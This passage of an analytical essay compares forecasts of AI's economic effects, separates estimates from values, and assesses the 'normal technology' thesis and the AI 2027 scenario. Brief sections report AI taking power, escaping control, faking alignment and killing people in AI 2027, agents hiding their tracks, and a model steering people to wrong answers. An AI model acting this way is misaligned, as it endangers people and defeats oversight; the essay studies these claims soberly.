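where *A* is the output from a unit of capital, *ρ* is how strongly households prefer consuming now to consuming later, *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year, and *η* measures how much households dislike uneven consumption. Korinek and Suh set these at 0.5, 0.04, 0.1 and 2, which gives 0.18. If *A* were 0.4 instead, growth would be 13%.

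This formula doesn't depend on when full automation arrives. In the faster scenario, automation takes five years instead of 20, and the economy settles at the same 18%, only sooner. So the 5.2 in the table describes ten years at that pace, whenever they come, rather than the next ten years. AI Frontiers' chart, however, applies the rate to American GDP from 2026 to 2035.

GATE's 30% figure needs even more care. The model links spending on computing power to the share of human tasks that AI can do, and that share to growth. Anyone can change the settings on a website, and Epoch AI warns users that the results depend on the assumptions they enter and are not its own forecasts, and that the numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, admits that the default settings are unrealistic in having the world immediately spend 20% of its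 output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on developing AI.

At least one of the default run's forecasts already looks wrong. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points out that the run had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. That year is now weeks away, and American growth is still in single digits. Less aggressive settings produce lower but still unusually high growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, a version with cautious investors and workers who can't easily change jobs still has growth at 12% once AI has automated 40% of tasks.

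Cunningham reproduces a remark in which Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE paper, says that with some reasonable settings the model gives American growth averaging 30% over the next ten years. Erdil himself expects much less growth in that decade, and says his own timelines for 30% are longer.

A scenario becomes a forecast only when someone says how likely it is. Suppose one economist gives a 10% chance to growth of 18% and a 90% chance to growth of 2%, for an average of 3.6%. Another economist who is sure of 2% disagrees with the first about that 10% chance. Korinek and colleagues decline to give probabilities for their three scenarios, so expecting the "modest" case does not in itself contradict their "extreme" one.

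### Which figures still contradict each other

The clearest conflict left in the table is between Acemoglu and the OECD. Both estimate AI's likely effect on American TFP over roughly the same decade, but Acemoglu's ceiling is about 0.07 percentage points a year and the bottom of the OECD's range is 0.25. No choice of units will reconcile these estimates, so at least one side is wrong about how many tasks AI affects, how much it saves on each, or how gains in one industry spread to others.

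Acemoglu's and Penn Wharton's estimates are much closer than they look. If output rises by about 1.5 times the gain in total factor productivity, as the OECD's figures suggest, Acemoglu's estimate implies about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year, compared with Penn Wharton's 0.15. Ordinary swings in quarterly growth would hide a difference of 0.05 points for many years.

Goldman Sachs's economists expect AI to raise annual productivity growth by 1.5 points for ten years after businesses have widely adopted it, and they note that earlier productivity booms began around 20 years after the breakthrough. Their forecast contradicts Acemoglu's if that decade starts now, but if it starts in the 2040s, he could accept it without revising his own forecast for the next ten years. They would probably still disagree about AI's eventual effect, but the two published numbers don't establish that.

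Neither of the big scenarios contradicts Acemoglu's forecast. Acemoglu could accept that full automation would bring growth of 18% but deny that anything close to it will happen within ten years. The scenarios don't straightforwardly contradict each other either, because conditional claims conflict only if they assume the same conditions, and GATE describes world growth while automation is under way, whereas Korinek and Suh describe a model economy that has finished adjusting.

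That removes most of the apparent conflict between the top and bottom of the table, but people who quote the 18% or the 30% often do expect something like it. When they say so and give a date, they are making a forecast that contradicts Acemoglu's by a very wide margin.

### What GDP leaves out

Every figure in the table concerns productivity or output. An effect on people's lives can be large without showing up in either. GDP values things at the price people pay, and many people pay nothing for AI chatbots. *Consumer surplus* is the difference between the most someone would pay for a product and its actual price.

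Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, according to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The four leading sellers took in about $7 billion from it in the United States that year. On these numbers, someone judging AI by its sales would miss most of its value to users.

In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). Each person's sum was picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, the researchers worked out that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. By July the figure had reached $183 billion,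 according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, because there were more users, although the value per user had fallen slightly.

That surplus is about 0.6% of American GDP, close to what Acemoglu expects AI to add to total factor productivity over a decade. Someone could accept both numbers, because the surplus is a benefit to users that GDP mostly excludes, while Acemoglu's estimate is of productivity.

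The survey estimate is much less reliable than a GDP figure because nobody lost access to AI and people may not know what payment they would accept. A few enthusiasts also account for much of the total. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. Someone could therefore cite the same survey to say that chatbots are worth little to the typical user or that they are worth $172 billion a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out possible harms, such as addiction or the loss of skills.

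Goods that become almost free pose a related problem. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94% a year, so a dollar buys roughly 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, but the amount of AI produced, adjusted for this fall in price, grew by over 2,000% a year.

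GDP counts little of that growth. Businesses use much of AI's output to make other things, so national accounts subtract it, just as they subtract the flour a baker buys. Official statisticians also adjust for quality much more cautiously than Korinek and McKelvey do. That caution may be right, because the two measure quality by scores on benchmark tests, and an AI model with a better score isn't necessarily worth more to the person using it. Korinek and McKelvey think that GDP still does its main job well and want their measure to be used alongside it.

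*AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, an opinion article in the Gulf Times, distinguishes AI's effect on GDP from its effect on human welfare. It argues that much AI use cancels out. If every marketing department gets better at persuading the same customers, for example, consumers gain nothing. Yet the article also predicts that AI will bring "huge human-welfare benefits almost for free". Someone who read only the title would assume the author thinks AI doesn't matter much.

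### Power, safety and growth

A change in who holds power may be even harder to see in GDP. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, argued this in a 2020 essay, *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds*. Kokotajlo is most concerned with the point after which people can no longer do much to prevent an AI catastrophe. That point could come before growth speeds up. An AI system might give its owners, or gain for itself, a decisive advantage while the economy was still growing by 2% or 3% a year, in which case faster GDP growth would come too late to serve as a warning.

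Anton Korinek, whose simulation produced the 18%, has a different reason for doubting GDP. His *Comments on GWP Growth* reviews a report for Open Philanthropy on whether "explosive growth" (above 30% a year) is plausible, and his first reaction was to ask "growth in what?" Korinek imagines two islands that trade with each other, one inhabited by humans and the other by AIs. The humans sell oil, and the AIs sell services that improve very quickly. But those services are only a small part of what humans consume, and the AIs' demand for energy raises the price of oil for everyone. Human GDP rises modestly while the AI island's output nearly doubles every year. Korinek called this kind of take-off, with human GDP stagnating, one of his central scenarios.

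The best reply to Kokotajlo is that AI able to overturn the balance of power could also do a great deal of paid work. If abilities improve gradually, weaker systems will do much of that work first, and output will rise before control is at stake. Powerful AI also needs chips, electricity and data centres, and Korinek and McKelvey say investment in data centres is the part of the AI boom already visible in official statistics. Unlike power, GDP also has a unit, agreed rules for measuring it and a long record.

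This reply works if progress is gradual and companies sell what they build. It works less well if a company keeps its best system for its own use, or if the crucial change takes a few months, since GDP figures come out quarterly and are later revised. Kokotajlo's objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on GDP alone, though GDP is still worth using when the claim is about output. Someone who is mainly worried about losing control of AI would do better to give the probability of a specific event by 2035 than to defend a growth forecast that the worry doesn't depend on.

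## How an estimate of importance differs from a value judgement

Two people can agree on the quantity, the place, the date and the probability, and still disagree about how important AI is. An *estimate* is a claim about what will happen and how likely it is. A *value*, as the word is used here, is a view about how much an outcome counts compared with other outcomes. "Important" mixes the two. A simple way to see the mixture is to list the outcomes AI might have, multiply the probability of each by how much it counts, and add up the results:

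importance = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

The *p*s are estimates and the *v*s are values. Few people do this sum explicitly, but it shows how people who agree on the probabilities can reach different rankings because their values differ.

Suppose Ruth and Omar, two board members of a charity, are discussing whether AI or a certain disease is the more important problem. They agree that the disease will kill 12 million people over the next 20 years. They also agree that AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that if it doesn't, another 80 billion will be born over the next few centuries. For simplicity, they ignore AI's benefits.

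Omar counts only people who are already alive. For him, the expected loss from AI is 0.1% of 8 billion, or 8 million lives, so the disease is more important. Ruth gives the same weight to people who would never be born. For her, the expected loss is 0.1% of 88 billion, or 88 million lives, and AI is far more important. Someone who gives each future person a fraction *w* of the weight of a living one will rank AI first if

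0.001 × (8 + 80*w*) billion > 12 million

which means *w* > 0.05. So it is enough to think that a future person counts for more than a twentieth as much as a living one.

Omar could also come to rank AI first without caring about future generations. He might decide that losing everyone at once is more than one and a half times as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Or he might keep his values but raise his estimate of the chance of extinction above 0.15%. Someone who knows only that he ranks AI above the disease can't tell which of these happened.

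### The fix-the-numbers test

One way to find out whether a dispute is about estimates or values is to ask both people to accept, for the sake of argument, the same probabilities for every outcome that either of them cares about. If that ends the dispute, they were disagreeing about estimates. Otherwise, they differ over values or over words, and having them restate their positions without the disputed word should show which.

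A difference in values may not show up under one set of numbers. If Ruth and Omar both suppose that the chance of extinction is 1%, Omar's expected loss from AI rises to 80 million lives, and he ranks AI first, as Ruth does. Their values still differ, but at that probability the difference no longer affects the ranking. It is safer to try several probabilities, including the ones each side believes.

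The list of outcomes also has to be complete. If Omar privately expects the disease to start a war, he and Ruth may still disagree after they have settled the other numbers, and an observer could wrongly attribute their disagreement to a difference in values.

### "Modest" and "disappointing"

Some adjectives seem to describe the size of an effect but also express an attitude to it. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest, has said that a gain of half a percent over ten years should not be belittled. Someone else could call the same gain disappointing. In an American economy of about $31 trillion, half a percent is roughly $155 billion a year, or about $450 per person.

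Once that number is fixed, much of the conflict disappears. Someone who calls the gain "disappointing" is comparing it with what people hoped for or were promised, while someone who refuses to belittle it may be comparing it with no gain at all. Both can be right, and one person could hold both views. The two differ in values only if they understand each other's comparison and still disagree about how much the gain counts, for example whether it makes up for the distress of the people who lose their jobs in the process.

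The word "modest" is similar. Karger and colleagues call the acceleration in productivity implied by economists' forecasts "modest by historical standards", comparing it with the information technology boom of the late 1990s, which arguably added 0.65 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They calculate that the economists' forecasts imply an acceleration from AI of roughly half that by 2030 and about the same by 2050.

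Anyone can check the comparison for 2030. But if AI's contribution in 2050 matches that of the 1990s boom, it is modest only if the boom was modest too. A reader who remembers the boom as a revolution could accept every figure and still deny that AI's contribution is modest. If the two sides agreed on the figures and kept arguing, they might be negotiating over how to use the word "modest".

### Similar forecasts, different policies

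If estimates and values are separate, people with similar forecasts should sometimes want very different policies. The survey by Karger and colleagues seems to show this. Economists and the general public made similar forecasts of growth and employment, but 57.1% of the public supported a job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of the economists. The federal government would fund a job paying at least $15 an hour, with benefits, for any adult who wanted one, using revenue from a 0.5% value-added tax.

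People who agree about where the economy is heading can still disagree about what a policy would do to it, so the two groups do not necessarily have different values. Karger and colleagues therefore also asked about the policy's effects. The median economist expected the guarantee to raise the share of adults who are working or looking for work by 1 percentage point by 2030, and to leave growth unchanged. The public expected it to raise that share by 2 points and growth by 0.1 points. If AI advanced rapidly, both groups expected the guarantee to raise participation by 2 points.

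These differences look too small to explain a fourfold gap in support. The economists' beliefs about how the policy would work may explain it better. In written comments, some expected the guarantee to create "expensive make-work" or to draw people away from more productive jobs. A member of the public who came to share those beliefs might well stop supporting the policy.

A clearer example is a proposed tax on the electricity used by large AI operations, with the government paying the revenue out to consumers. The median forecast among both the public and the economists was that the tax would have no effect on growth or labour force participation, yet 55.2% of the public supported it, against 30.5% of the economists. One group may care more about sharing AI's profits. But Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of only those two effects, so the groups may also have had different expectations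 about others, such as how much money consumers would receive.

The economists' answers show that those two effects don't determine support. They expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any of the other five policies, but they liked it least. They expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or participation, yet 62.3% supported it, some because they thought it would help keep society stable. The survey is therefore good evidence that a forecast of AI's economic effects doesn't settle what someone wants done about them. It is much weaker evidence that values explain the gap between economists and the public. Measuring that would require asking people whether they would support a guarantee that employed a stated number of people, at a stated cost, to do work of a stated value.

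### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Another approach is to break people's arguments into steps and find where they diverge. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) does this with 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many prominent figures in AI. Two language models independently broke each argument into its premises, and a third reconciled their results.

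The researchers sort premises into five types: causal claims ("automation produces wealth gaps"), forecasts, judgements that something is good or bad, statements of present fact, and definitions. They then use models to compare an optimistic argument with a pessimistic one on the same topic and look for the *root* of the disagreement, a conflict that doesn't depend on any earlier one. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the models do this by checking whether a later conflict would disappear if the speakers settled an earlier one, which is close to fixing the numbers.

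Disagreements about jobs stemmed from a causal claim or a forecast in about 86% of cases and from a value in only 6.7%. Truong and colleagues trace the dispute about jobs mainly to causal premises, and conclude that both this dispute and the one about human extinction involve little disagreement over moral values.

The revision also shows how often optimists and pessimists don't contradict each other. The models classified 2,358 pairs of arguments about jobs by whether one person could accept both conclusions. They classified only 869 pairs (37%) as real disagreements, compared with 82% of the pairs about extinction.

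In separate interviews, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both said they expect automation to eliminate jobs. The models identified four sources of disagreement between the two men. Two are causal questions about whether the gains will spread widely or widen the gap between rich and poor, and whether the labour market will correct itself without new policies. The other two are questions of value about whether the transition is desirable, and whether a change that helps people on average but harms many of them warrants an emergency response.

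Truong and colleagues may be too quick to present this as a rare case in which values matter as much as mechanisms. If Altman came to believe that the gains would go to a few people and that displaced workers would not find new jobs, he might be as alarmed as Dalio. The two value differences would then depend on the causal ones and would not be root disagreements. One person could also approve of moving people into better jobs, as Altman does, and deplore polarisation and unequal education, as Dalio does.

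The models found no difference in values between the economist Paul Krugman and the investor Kai-Fu Lee. They classified the two as disagreeing about whether machines are already replacing workers on a large scale and whether they will. Krugman says he might reconsider his view of a universal basic income if robots were taking all our jobs, so his position on the policy depends partly on an estimate. Measurement can settle whether large-scale replacement has begun, and later events will show whether it is coming. But Krugman and Lee may disagree less than the models' classification suggests. Krugman's denial that robots are taking *all* our jobs is compatible with Lee's prediction that routine jobs will go first and that work requiring dexterity or creativity will last longer.

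None of the disputes about jobs clearly survives the fix-the-numbers test, but a dispute about AI companionship does. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the AI companion app Replika, says that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better immediately. In a separate interview, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman worries about AI personas on dating platforms because he thinks real human company is better. He could accept Kuyda's 80% without changing his mind. The models classed every conflict between these two arguments as evaluative.

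The 6.7% figure for jobs probably understates the role of values. Truong and colleagues define an evaluative premise as a claim that something is good or bad, but people who agree on that can still disagree about how good or bad it is. Ruth and Omar both think human extinction would be terrible, so this method could easily miss the difference that leads them to rank AI differently. Speakers on the podcast also left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, so the models had to infer them and would tend to fill the gaps with values that almost everyone shares.

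### Is a reading of history a value?

Truong and colleagues say that much of the dispute about jobs is over whether earlier patterns of technological change apply to AI, which they treat as a causal question. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue instead that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as "subjective, philosophical disagreements" about the history and future of technological change, rather than objective disagreements about the technology itself.

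Fisher and Severini distinguish "transformationalists", who think continued AI development will change society profoundly, from "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. They focus on three questions that divide the camps: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame a prediction should cover, and how technology develops in the long run. They set aside whether AI's effect will be good or bad, so they don't use "subjective" simply to mean that the camps want different things.

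The inventor Ray Kurzweil says history shows that any single technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off, but that new technologies build on the old ones and rise more steeply, so overall progress stays exponential. A skeptic can conclude from the same history that AI will level off too, with no guarantee that anything steeper will follow.

A reading of history like Kurzweil's affects how important people think AI is only by changing their estimates of how likely each outcome is, so it is not a value in the sense used here. Suppose Ruth accepts his reading and Omar rejects it, but they assign the same probability to every outcome of AI. They could still argue about the past, but their readings of it would give them no reason to disagree about how important AI is.

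It works more like a rule for producing estimates than an estimate itself, because it determines which past cases people compare with AI and how far they extend a trend. Careful people can choose different rules, and to that extent Fisher and Severini are right to call the disagreement subjective. But evidence can still count against a rule. They mention the American historian Henry Adams, who studied how fast coal extraction was doubling and predicted in the early 1900s that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Progress is fast but not infinite, so Adams's rule failed. Kurzweil's rule can be tested similarly in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge. His further claim that the spread of order is the "purpose" of technological change is harder to test, because no specific prediction follows from it.

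Values do enter through two other parts of Fisher and Severini's account. Choosing a time frame partly means choosing which question to answer, but it can also reflect how much someone cares about people born a century from now. Fisher and Severini also separate "strong" transformationalists, who call a radical change inevitable, from "weak" ones, who call it likely. They trace the difference to people's tolerance for epistemic risk, roughly the risk of believing something false. How much of that risk to accept depends partly on whether one thinks a false alarm is worse than a missed warning. If both groups gave probabilities, their estimates might be similar.

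People can also disagree about what should count as evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments that AI could destroy humanity because he thinks they contain no testable hypotheses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of that danger, describes specific steps by which an AI system could escape human control. Truong and colleagues observe that this dispute is partly about what kind of claim counts as evidence, and they acknowledge that their five types don't include a separate one for such disagreements. Agreeing on the numbers would end the argument about the size of the danger, but Andreessen and Yudkowsky would still disagree about how to arrive at them.

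## What "normal technology" and "transformative AI" claim

Narayanan and Kapoor describe electricity as both normal and transformative, although people often treat "normal technology" and "transformative AI" as the names of opposite camps. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls electricity and the internet "transformative, general-purpose technologies" and counts both as normal. "General-purpose" means that many industries can use them for many purposes. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls advanced AI transformative too. Arguing that AI is transformative therefore doesn't refute their claim that it is normal.

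Kapoor and colleagues chart people's views by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable system and its effects. Kapoor and colleagues rate themselves high on both. They say many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks.

"AI as Normal Technology" contrasts "normal" technology with the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. According to the magazine Prospect, we think of the world as before and after electricity or the internet, yet neither created a new species nor required a thorough overhaul of laws, economies and politics.

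### Description, prediction and prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor use the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction, and a prescription. They describe present-day AI as a tool. They predict that it will remain a tool under human control for the foreseeable future, and that its largest effects will take decades. They also argue that people should treat AI like other powerful technologies.

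Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. A reader might agree that the systems of 2026 are tools but doubt that those of 2035 will be. A minister might expect AI to remain a tool but think it reckless to plan on that basis.

The prescription also makes the prediction harder to test. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction" and accepts that human choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. If people lost control of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor could say either that their forecast had been wrong or that people had ignored their advice. They also describe what they consider the median outcome without giving probabilities, so it is hard to say how much any particular event should surprise them.

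### From a new method to a changed institution

The prediction of slow effects depends on a chain of four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give an example of each stage: large language models, an AI code editor, people making simple apps with it, and extreme personalization. A review in the online law journal Jotwell applies a three-stage version to legal work. A new language model is an invention, a research tool for lawyers built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool.

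Each stage has its own speed limit. Individuals change their habits slowly but fairly predictably. Institutions change much less predictably, because adapting them often requires many people to act together. In the guide's example, air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are clear.

Removing the delay at one stage leaves the others in place. AI companies can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think it feels dramatically faster because everyone has to decide immediately whether to use each new feature. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet at work or at a friend's house before they could afford it at home.

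The guide supports this with figures from the early years of chatbots. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are good evidence that people don't adopt everything they can access, but weak evidence about the agents of 2026, which can take over a whole piece of work instead of answering a question about it.

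### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor base their doubts about self-improving AI on limits outside the system. For example, even if an AI designed a drug in an hour, it would still take time for patients to take it and for doctors to observe its effects.

The guide adds two reasons why faster work may produce little. Earlier technologies have sped up much of what was easy to speed up, so AI often improves a step that wasn't the bottleneck. And in competitive fields, such as law and scientific research, competitors can use their gains to outdo each other. If AI lets both parties to a lawsuit write twice as many motions, neither party is better off and the court has more to read.

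People choose to keep some of these limits. For example, a rule that a doctor must sign every prescription slows AI down only while the rule is in force. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI "are (and should be)" external, which is again partly a recommendation.

*Intelligence Isn't Power*, the title of an October 2026 interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, fairly summarises this part of the thesis. According to the programme's description, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for those to provide a road map.

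In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the "normal technology" framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In a later note that year about Anthropic's measurements of its own automation, he predicted that automating even 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden break, because people would do the work in between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He makes an exception for "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop without enough points of human oversight, because the balance between human and AI control could then break.

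Narayanan's emphasis has shifted since September 2025. The guide applied the framework even to self-improving AI, said that researchers were nowhere close to building it, and admitted only in a footnote that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if they succeed. By July 2026, Narayanan had made the exception for self-improving AI part of his main statement and was telling his audience to take recursive self-improvement seriously. The newer version is easier to defend, because if self-improving AI overturned the economy, Narayanan could say that the framework had stopped applying. But it also covers less, so nobody can use it to show that self-improving AI won't overturn the economy.

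### The charge of emptiness

The computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in 2026 that any still-viable version of the thesis either is a truism or stretches the meaning of "normal". The Effective Altruism Forum post that called the name a misnomer made a similar complaint about the word.

Narayanan and Kapoor nearly agree that their thesis is a truism. In their guide, they call it a very weak claim and "almost tautological in many readers' minds." They think it is worth stating because another worldview contradicts it, and they observe that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

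As logic, this is right. If some people sincerely deny a statement and understand it, the statement is probably not a tautology. But the reply only helps if those people deny the same statement that everyone else finds obvious. The thesis can mean at least three things:

- Steps come between a new capability and its effect on society. This is true of any technology. Even an AI that seized power in a week would have to take steps to do it.
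- Those steps will take decades, even if capabilities advance quickly, because people and institutions change slowly. This could be false.
- AI will seem normal, in the everyday sense of the word. This could also be false, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim it.

Casper's charge of truism applies to the claim about steps, and the charge of straining a word applies to the label "normal". Narayanan expects the jobs of the future to be "radically different", and Kapoor and colleagues think that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". Few people would call that normal. These expectations also fit poorly with Prospect's explanation that normal technologies don't require an overhaul of laws, economies and politics. The authors reply that they are only saying people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal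 and abnormal ones. This clarifies what they mean but doesn't make "normal" a good word for it.

Neither charge applies to the claim about decades. Casper could answer that events have already refuted that claim, since the charge concerns only versions of the thesis that are *still* viable. Whether the thesis is empty therefore depends partly on how well the evidence so far supports its testable claims.

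The word "normal" can also describe how people adopt a technology. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a set of remarks to a meeting of historians, says that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Someone could accept this and still expect AI's long-run effect to be extraordinary.

### Claims that could turn out false

A test has to match what the thesis claims, and *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on AI agents, shows how easily a test can fail to do so. It predicts that agents' success will rise sharply once their software environments pass a certain threshold, beyond which automatic checking lets improvements compound. It interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as predicting a gradual rise, and promises to retract its own claim if the data show a smooth curve.

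That is a clear commitment, but a sharp rise would be little evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". The guide tells readers not to move towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, or away from it because of a breakthrough tomorrow. This is consistent, but it means that most AI news has no direct bearing on the central thesis, and the evidence has to come from how people use AI and what effects follow.

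Narayanan and Kapoor do make two predictions about capability. They think there are few real tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess, and they name two at which they expect it not to. One is forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. They think good teams already come close to the *irreducible error*, the uncertainty that no forecaster could remove with the available data. They therefore expect that more computation will soon do little to improve forecasts, whereas in chess it keeps finding better moves.

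AI forecasting results have gone a long way towards testing this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

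The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute warns that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating are essential to their normal method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is still strong here because Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction about teams.

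The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a more recent human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, soon after Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, the professionals had won by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

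The prediction has held so far, but the human lead that made it look safe has almost gone. What happens next depends on how far it is possible to outperform the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond them instead of levelling off near their level. It makes three rough estimates of the limit by analogy with past advances, including computers' lead over people at chess. If a prediction market gives a 50% chance to something that will happen, these estimates imply that the best possible AI would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%.

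The blog explains why 54% would be exciting, while granting that it may sound disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor set no threshold for "meaningfully". If AI ends up four points better than the best teams, they could say that the prediction held and their critics could say that it failed, even though the two sides might agree about every score. To prevent this merely verbal dispute, they would have to name a number before the result is known.

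They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. People took a quiz for money while a persuader, either another person or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into right or wrong answers. The model was more persuasive in both directions, and quiz takers earned less when it steered them toward wrong answers.

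This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no special training. The quiz takers thought the wrong answers were right, so they didn't know they were acting against their own interest. Tricking someone about a quiz question may be much easier than getting them to knowingly hand over their savings. Narayanan and Kapoor would need to say which kind of persuasion they meant.

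In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reviewed their own record in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing models, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are across tasks. They think their "continuity hypothesis" has held up, because agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks.

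| Claim | What would count against it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's large economic and social effects will take decades | AI remakes most major industries within a few years | Open |
| Automating every task in most cognitive jobs will not cause a sudden break | A sudden break in employment or output once AI does all those tasks | Open |
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at geopolitical forecasting | A clear lead over teams that confer and use tools | Roughly level |
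| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others against their interest | A clear lead over trained persuaders | Under pressure from results with untrained people |
| Dangerous behaviour will become apparent before it does serious harm | Serious harm without earlier public warning | Has held so far, according to Kapoor and Narayanan |
| Companies will take basic precautions to control their systems | Companies neglect known precautions | Too confident, by the authors' own account |

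To support the claim about complete automation, Narayanan points to software engineering. AI writes nearly all the code on many teams, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He calls this a precedent, not a guarantee. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the remaining human work may not be safe, because companies could pay people to record themselves doing whatever AI can't yet do, including managing other AIs, and train the next model on the recordings. If that works for the tasks that are hardest to specify, the human bottleneck Narayanan describes would disappear.

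Some of the claims in the table could be wrong while others are right. The guide says that if its authors are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. It also says that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. The second statement is more useful for scoring the claims. If AI clearly beat humans at forecasting, that would damage the authors' account of human ability, but it would not show that hospitals and courts can reorganize themselves in less than a decade.

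### What AI 2027 predicts

*AI 2027* gives far more specific dates. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to speed up research on the next. By March 2027, OpenBrain has AI that codes better than its best engineers and is cheap enough to run in very large numbers. In August it has AI that is better at AI research than the best human researchers, and by the end of the year it has AI that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

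The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival, its AI only pretends to share human goals, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can understand and control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

*AI 2027* presents 2027 as the single most likely year, but its authors' medians at the time were somewhat later. A median is the date by which something is as likely as not to have happened. When an event can be delayed for a very long time but can't happen before today, the median is usually later than the most likely date. Comparing the year in the title with Narayanan and Kapoor's "median outcome" therefore makes the two forecasts look slightly further apart than they are.

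*AI 2027* also makes several predictions at once, and some could prove right while others prove wrong. For example, AI might become a superb researcher on schedule without remaking the economy within a decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, wrote a forecast in 2021 of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. One earlier forecast is weak evidence, but it is a reason to trust the new one's technical predictions more than its social ones.

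### Definitions of transformative AI

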